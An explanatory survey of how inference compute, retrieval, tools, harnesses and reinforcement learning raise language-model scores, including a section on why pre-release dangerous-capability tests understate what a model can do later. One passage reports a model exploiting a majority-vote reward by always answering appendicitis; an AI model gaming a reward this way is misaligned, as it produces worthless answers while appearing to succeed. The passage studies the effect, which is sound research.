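### More training or more computation per answer

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between training a model and running it. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, so training a model on a trillion tokens takes about as much as writing 3 trillion, or about 107 million answers of 28,000 tokens each. A popular service might write more answers than that, and the computation used for each answer then matters more than the computation used for training.

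*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the compute used for training and for answering in one formula, and looks for the way to reach a given pass@k with the least total compute. It recommends smaller models trained on much more text than would be best if only training counted. A model with half as many parameters needs half as much compute per answer, so the developer can generate twice as many answers with the same compute. But models trained for that long also gain the least if the developer later enlarges them. Because the recommendation relies on pass@k, it applies mainly to problems whose answers can be checked.

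To weigh model size against number of answers, Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal computation per question, which allows the small model about nine answers for each one from the large model. The small model had higher coverage on grade-school problems, harder mathematics and formal proofs, but the large model was almost always the better choice for competitive programming.

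Without a checker, the exchange rate on the grade-school problems is much worse. Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the same answers.

| Model and method | Grade-school problems correct |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, one answer | 77% |
| 8 billion parameters, vote among up to 10,000 | 87% |
| 8 billion parameters, perfect checker, 10,000 answers | 100% |
| 70 billion parameters, one answer | 93% |

The vote had already leveled off at 87%, so no number of votes from the small model would match one answer from the large model. With a perfect checker, the small model does better than the large one.

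*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same dependence in a simplified mathematical model of learning, in which a scorer picks the best of several answers. Drawing more answers is a better use of computation than training the model more if the scorer is accurate and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

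## Giving a fixed model memory, retrieved text and tools

Extra computation can't supply information that is missing from both a model's weights and its input. Developers can supply that information without changing the weights by adding examples, documents or tool output to the input. The program that assembles this input and calls the model is called a harness or scaffold.

### Examples in the prompt

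The simplest addition is a few solved examples. A hospital could put ten radiology reports with their billing codes before a new report, and a language model will often follow the pattern and give a code for the new one. This is called in-context learning.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*) trained small transformers to infer hidden rules, to test how far this ability extends beyond the tasks in the training data. In a simplified version with two inputs, the rule might be to multiply the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and add the results. If the prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 0.6 and (0, 1) gives 0.8, the model should answer 1.4 for (1, 1). The real task had ten inputs and 50 examples per prompt.

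Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. In training, all the rules lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the models handled new rules from the training region well but did worse outside it. With larger angles, they did about equally well on rules in every direction, even those nearly opposite the fixed one. When the examples contained random errors, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

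This result is less impressive than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a region of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions. The test rules were also linear, like the training rules. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a familiar kind of rule with unfamiliar numbers, but not that they can learn a new kind of rule from a prompt.

Given only a few examples, models trained on a narrow region predicted more accurately within it than least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, because they had learned which rules were likely. Models trained on too few rules fitted those rules but failed on new ones, even from the same region.

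More experience in the input can also lower performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents (language models that act repeatedly in an environment) play seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents based on GPT-5.5. They helped agents based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher setting.

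### Retrieved documents

A hospital's full records don't fit into a prompt, so the harness has to select a few. It typically searches for the documents most similar to the question, much as Hardt and Sun's system did, but adds their text to the prompt instead of training the model on them. A second model may sort the candidates by relevance before the harness adds any to the prompt.

Retrieval can greatly improve a model's answers to factual questions. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 1.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without retrieval and 74.0% with it.

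Retrieval fails if the collection lacks the answer. Wikipedia contains over 70% of SimpleQA's answers, but common copies of it leave out many tables and information boxes. The Llama model scored 59.1% with one such copy from June 2025 and 69.0% with a more complete copy from the same month.

The search can also miss a document that is there. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The harness allowed two searches, and the second only restated the question. In 128 attempts, the harness never found the article about the producer, George Litto. A revised harness used the second search to look up what the first had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the same model then answered correctly 122 times.

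Even when the search succeeds, the model may ignore the retrieved text. Fang and colleagues suspect that models ignore the text more often than they are misled by it, but their evidence is only indirect. Adding retrieval changed fewer answers than doubling the model's size did.

### Tools

To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a few lines of code. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A search engine mainly adds information, while a code interpreter mainly adds computation. With an interpreter, a model could follow Lee's 1,000 room swaps by writing a short program instead of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

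A simple harness can also add computation by calling the model repeatedly. Suppose a model can only look up whether there is a direct flight between two cities, and a traveler wants to know if any series of flights leads from Oslo to Lima. The harness keeps a list of cities the traveler can reach, starting with Oslo. It queries the model about direct flights from each city on the list and adds new destinations until the list stops growing. For 100 cities, this takes at most 9,900 queries.

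In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits holds, no transformer of fixed depth can answer the traveler's question for every map in one pass. Writing about $\log n$ intermediate steps doesn't remove this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a model could do the search without the harness if it wrote many more steps.

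Access to a tool is useful only if the model uses it well. Toolformer, a 2023 language model that could call a calculator, a search engine and a translator, did much better on math and factual questions but hardly improved at translation. Rodionov found a similar problem with instructions. In unfamiliar games, his general agent did worse than an agent designed for those games, although both had the relevant information. When he had a script make the decisions about restarting a game, using a rule the model already had, the general agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

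He also changed one sentence in the agent's instructions to encourage it to stop and report when it had difficulties. Whenever it stopped, a script prompted it to continue and reminded it of the goal, but gave no advice. This raised average scores on the games by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The agent also used more tokens, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

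A 10-point gain on a math test and a 10-point gain on a history test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores 60% with a tool, and a model without the tool would need training compute $C'$ to score 60%. The compute-equivalent gain is

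$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The paper reports no new experiments. It uses published cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, which can use tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, math and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so on these questions tool use helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

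The table shows some of the enhancements they compared. The one-time cost is the extra training compute as a share of the original training compute, and the running cost is the compute per answer as a multiple of what it was before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
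| Retrieval while predicting text | Over 43 on one dataset; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on math | 0.05% | 200 |
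| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science; over 67 on math | 10% | 1 |

The research organization Epoch AI, in its summary page of the same title, concludes that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the one-time cost, and a developer who uses the best-of-100 method also pays 200 times as much for every answer.

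The measure can also exaggerate how much an enhancement helps. Suppose an enhancement adds 5 points to a score. If doubling the training compute adds 1 point, the gain is $2^5$, or 32. If doubling adds only half a point, the gain is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, although the enhancement is no more useful. One of Davidson and colleagues' extrapolations came to 1.2 million, and they warn that such figures are implausible. Many of the larger models in their comparisons had trained on too little text for their size, which made them easier to beat. With newer models, the estimated gain from chain of thought was smaller.

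These estimates describe models from 2020 to 2023. Developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, so current models already have some of these gains.

### Searching the training data again

Fang and colleagues made a more controlled estimate. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on the same public datasets, then let each model search those datasets while it answered questions. They fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score achieved with it. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

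| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The average gain is 4.9, but larger models gain less. The last figure is also the least certain, because it relies on extending the curve to almost three times the compute of the largest model trained.

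Results were similar when the search covered only about as much text as the model had trained on. Retrieval therefore helped mostly by restoring access to text that the model had not fully absorbed in training. The datasets contain 14.1% of MMLU's test questions, but removing documents that overlapped with the questions hardly changed the MMLU results, so leaked questions don't explain the gain.

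Retrieval can also be combined with repeated sampling. On the same test, the Llama model scored 71.6% on its own and 82.1% when it used retrieval with more varied documents and took a vote among several answers. Fang and colleagues estimate that this gain is equivalent to using 11 times the training compute, but they had to apply a curve from their own models to the Llama model, which was trained on different data.

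Here, voting alone gave a gain of a factor of 2.1 and retrieval alone 3.6. Together they gave 8.1, slightly more than the product of the two, which is about 7.5. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined enhancements would give less than the product of their separate gains.

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the same measure to early reasoning models. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more training compute to do as well on three math and science benchmarks as o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

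### One model, two scores

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter even when it provides no documents or tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

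The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own way of managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets too long. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

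| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Extra computation can't explain this, because the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

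A test from two months earlier suggests why. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness then deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

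Many news reports, including TNW's, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Does the gain belong to the model or the software?

The adapter gave Astra no rules, solutions or tools. It only preserved what the model itself had worked out, so the ability to understand these games must have been in the weights already. On this view, the model performs below its ability in the Standard harness, much as a chess player would do worse if someone erased their memory after every move.

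But under the Standard harness, Astra could write down whatever it needed, and its notes were evidently not good enough, so the lower score measures a real weakness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games this way. It now reports both scores, because a common harness makes it fairer to compare companies' models, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the software its developer designed for it.

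How much the software adds depends on the model, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the software's share. Similar settings added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, though on different sets of games. Even with its memory preserved, Sol scored far below Astra, so good memory alone is not enough to solve the games.

The distinction is even less clear when the model writes its own software. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could run code while playing. For a maze with guards, it wrote a navigation program, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game.

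For simpler tasks, the choice of harness may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a benchmark of software problems ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this trend doesn't hold for every task.

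Strands Agents reports an even larger effect from its own harness. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This vendor's claim needs independent confirmation.

### More reliable answers or new ones

A better harness could make a model succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally, or let it solve problems it previously could not. Kim and colleagues used pass@k to distinguish these two effects. They had another AI system improve the harnesses of several models, then ran each model up to 128 times per problem.

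The new harness raised a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 25 percentage points on 100 legal cases in which it had to name the criminal charges. Most of the gain came from cases the model could already solve. With 64 attempts per case, it solved 53 cases using the old harness and 56 using the new one, gaining seven and losing four. With one attempt per case, a 120-billion-parameter model using the old harness was 16 points less accurate than the smaller model using the new one, but with 64 attempts per case it solved 60.

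When the model could search or act, the new harness sometimes let it solve problems it couldn't solve with the old one, as in the question about *Blow Out*. In a set of simulated phone and computer apps, the new harness raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model also reached 92% with the old harness and more reasoning effort.

The improvements didn't always transfer to other tasks. The harness that did well on legal cases chose its instructions by the number and length of the possible labels. For a set of banking questions, it chose instructions that allowed several labels, although each question had only one right label. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels and was marked wrong. On three new datasets, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage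 points lower than with the original harness.

Training a model to imitate a harness doesn't necessarily preserve the gain either. Gai and colleagues used a harness that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times per math problem and combined its answers, reaching 43.6% accuracy. The same model, trained on transcripts of these runs and used without the harness, leveled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, but it may have been better at math to begin with.

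### What a test before release can establish

A test result applies to a model with a particular harness, set of tools and amount of computation. If someone later finds a better combination, the same weights can do more than the test showed. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. They also recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions at a lower score than the one considered dangerous.

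METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, likewise included a safety margin in its example protocol (2024). Later improvements could come from the developer before the next round of tests, or from outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for risky uses and restrict access, but it loses that control once other people have a copy.

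Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Suppose a benchmark measured a dangerous skill, and developers considered a score of 35% dangerous and took precautions at half that, 17.5%. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games would first have scored 13.3%, too low to trigger precautions, and then 38.3% after a change of two settings.

Anthropic built a buffer into its first safety policy in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. It also planned to repeat the tests every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

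Rules based on training compute can fail to cover such gains. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The most compute-intensive enhancement in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10% of the original training compute, and a new prompt, document collection or harness may need no training at all. Other EU rules can still apply to the finished product, but responsibility for the model usually stays with the original developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore calls on developers of the most capable models to leave a safety margin for improvements made after their assessment.

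## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out ability already there

Many of the reasoning models in the last two sections got part of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers start with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. RLVR has greatly raised scores in math and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

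### How rewards change a model

Suppose a training problem has the answer 408. The model writes eight solutions, choosing its words partly at random, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, the program would run tests on the model's code instead.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in many of these studies, compares each reward with that average. The right solutions score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns only from its own solutions, since nobody shows it how to solve the problem.

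If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. This suggests that GRPO is unlikely to reinforce a correct solution that the model almost never produces. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, it takes about 700,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it once. Training runs use far fewer samples per problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drew eight samples per problem in each of 20 passes through their training set, for a total of 160 per problem.

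Distillation doesn't have this limit. It trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, so it can make a solution more likely even if the weaker model would almost never have written it on its own.

### Ways around the limit

A solution may be very unlikely only because it is long. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 25% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 35% of the time. But the model needs some way to earn rewards before it can do all ten steps.

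One way is a curriculum that starts with one-step problems and gradually makes them longer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports choosing problems of the right difficulty. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 (the chance that at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct) only when the problems were at the edge of what the model could do and the original training text had not covered the tasks heavily.

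Partial credit is another way, but it requires a measure of progress. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them scored an unfinished solution by having the model complete it several times and counting the successes. Since no completion ever succeeded, every unfinished solution scored zero. All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though these two trained about five times longer than the others. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four worked. Partial credit might have helped if a separate program had checked the individual steps.

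The model can also learn short skills and combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four invented notations for algebra. In one of them, FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they give BACK(ec), 30 steps back. The models trained only on problems with one operation and were then tested on problems with two to five.

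Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. A model's performance on a long problem also correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps. But Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had done well before.

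Whether this counts as new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If a model does each of five steps correctly 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but 2,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. That is about 70 times as often as the base model, which could already solve it occasionally.

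Other experiments on combining skills disagree:

- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (5 + 7) × 3 = 36. Trained models could handle more numbers than in training, and expressions with a structure they had not seen.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate math skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but almost always failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
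- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already learned from two-part examples. Knowing how to solve each part was not enough.

These results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues' long problems repeat one kind of operation, while OMEGA's require finding a way to combine two different skills. Ordinary language models are also trained on text containing many multi-step calculations, so they can probably carry a result from one step to the next before reinforcement learning begins.

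### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

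In another run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. An example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

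At a 2% success rate, all eight training samples for the second problem fail 85% of the time, so the model seldom earns a reward on it. Meanwhile, rewards on other problems change the weights the model uses to solve it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the problems at risk are those the base model rarely solves, and protects them by keeping the trained model's behavior on them close to the base model's.

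Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the competition problems that the trained model could solve. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. A distilled model, by contrast, solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

Later work supports this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem before training, the model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were right. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favors but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

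### Problems gained and lost

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because the change in score combines gains and losses. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it later stopped solving a larger number.

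Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. Their other experiment is better evidence because it changed the training itself. They updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

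A model can't learn from failures alone under GRPO, but it can under a method that gives every wrong answer a negative score. The negative scores make those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the others. If a model gives one of two wrong answers 99.9% of the time, reducing that to 99% could make the right answer up to ten times as likely.

Training on problems the model has already solved at least once adds almost nothing to pass@256, because even if its true success rate on a problem is only one in eight, it is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on these problems can still raise single-attempt accuracy, but only for a while. On two difficult benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and 20th training passes, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

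Chen and colleagues therefore designed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Given 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a math competition, the base model solved 16, a model trained with GRPO solved 14, and one trained with the new method solved 19. But on three other benchmarks, the new method matched the base model's pass@256 or exceeded it by less than half a point. So the method mostly keeps training from reducing the number of problems a model can solve, and the evidence that it increases that number comes from a small test. The experiments used one training set and models of about the same size.

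### Longer training

Those who think reinforcement learning adds ability argue that ordinary training runs are too short to show it. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and ProRL periodically replaces that copy with the current model. ProRL reports that the trained model solved problems that the base model failed in every attempt.

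*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim for a new training objective, MaxRL. After 1,000 steps of MaxRL training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model could solve, plus three that neither had solved in 4,096 attempts each. If a model fails a problem in all 4,096 attempts, its success rate on that problem is below about one in 1,400, with 95% confidence.

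But one success in 4,096 attempts isn't strong evidence of ability either. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 98% chance of producing the right one at least once in that many attempts. The wording of the solutions is more informative than the final answers. Both the base model and the GRPO-trained model assigned very low probability to the MaxRL-trained model's correct solutions, which suggests that it had learned approaches the other two rarely use.

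The evidence on long training is still limited. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have leveled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The scorer didn't require the specified format, so the gain wasn't just better formatting. But it doesn't show that the base model couldn't have solved the additional problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a team that canceled a planned long run after a shorter one. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had failed. Canceling may have been sensible given a limited budget, but the account notes that the team never tested a recipe like ProRL, so its result doesn't contradict ProRL's claims.

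### Adapting models to a test before comparing them

A base model may also score badly because it doesn't give its answers in the form the test requires. Suppose a scorer counts only answers that the model puts in a box. A model that solves 60% of the problems but uses the box half the time scores 30%. Training that only taught it to always use the box would double its score.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by adapting every model to the test before comparing them. Each model went through two short stages:

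1. It practiced by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, which taught it the format.
2. It practiced on the test questions themselves without their answers. The program treated the most common of the model's answers to each question as correct and rewarded solutions that agreed with it.

In published results, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher than the base model on average. After every model went through both stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

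The models might have learned the particular test questions instead of the format. To check this, Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

The first stage was essential on a set of medical cases. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority. With both stages, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, to 42.3%.

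The experiment shows that a short run with one known answer gives about the same result as many published recipes that use far more. It doesn't compare trained models with an untrained one, because the adaptation is itself reinforcement learning. A reward for agreeing with the majority can only favor answers the model already gives most often, so those recipes probably taught the models little new mathematics. The experiment measures the average accuracy of small models, mostly on math, so it doesn't test the claim that longer training lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

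### What pass@k can settle

The disagreement depends heavily on pass@k, which counts a lucky guess as a success. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A base model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts, but someone choosing among the 30 answers at random would have a 99% chance of solving any one problem within 128 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32 for this reason. A smaller $k$ counts fewer lucky guesses, but it also misses the rare successes that the dispute is about.

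Guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions had sound reasoning. In programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, the base models also overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning.

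Reading solutions by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if another language model, the judge, approves the reasoning. The paper used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the judges by changing one number in the middle of correct solutions. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. They evidently didn't check the steps reliably, so their approval doesn't show whether a solution was more than a guess.

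Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting only problems that a model solves with some minimum success rate $\tau$. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of problems that meet this threshold, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

so pass@k is a weighted average over all thresholds. For $k = 1$ the weights are equal, and the result is ordinary accuracy. For $k = 256$, more than 92% of the weight lies on thresholds below 1%, so the measure hardly registers whether a model is reliable. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems that differed from those in training. KL-Cov is a training method that keeps a model's answers more varied.

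| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least 20% of the time | Problems solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models are far more reliable, but this measure can't show whether they can solve anything new, since a problem whose success rate rises from 1% to 85% counts the same as one whose rate rises from zero.

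The choice of problems also matters. *INFUSER* (2026), which proposes another way to train with reinforcement learning, compared a trained model with its base model on five benchmarks. The trained model stayed ahead through 128 attempts on the four math benchmarks, but the base model caught up at four attempts on the fifth, a set of general reasoning problems. The limit on answer length can matter too. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising it changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, because models often ran out of room before answering.

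Pass@k can therefore show that a base model occasionally solves a problem, provided that the answer is hard to guess or someone has checked the reasoning. If every attempt fails, the result shows only that the model's success rate is below some limit, not that the model is unable to solve the problem. None of these experiments covers the leading commercial models, whose base versions outsiders can't test.

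### The value of reliability

For most users, it matters little whether the ability was already there. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%. If a program can check the answers, the user needs 1.1 attempts on average instead of 100. The untrained model is practically useless without such a program.

Reliability also determines how long a task a model can finish, because errors accumulate over many steps. A model may learn nothing new about any single step and still become able to do a job it almost never finished before.

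### Which kind of capacity grows

Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so the network can represent the same functions as before, and training only selects a different one. The model also has access to the same information, unless the developer adds documents or tools.

The computation per token doesn't change either, but a model may learn to write longer solutions, which use more computation per answer and let it carry out a longer series of steps. This is the only one of the three kinds of capacity that reinforcement learning can increase by itself, and it increases what the model normally uses rather than what it could use. Base models can write long solutions too. Yue and colleagues picked out correct solutions to the hardest competition problems from 2,048 base-model samples. These solutions tended to be long, and the model often went back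 over its work in them.
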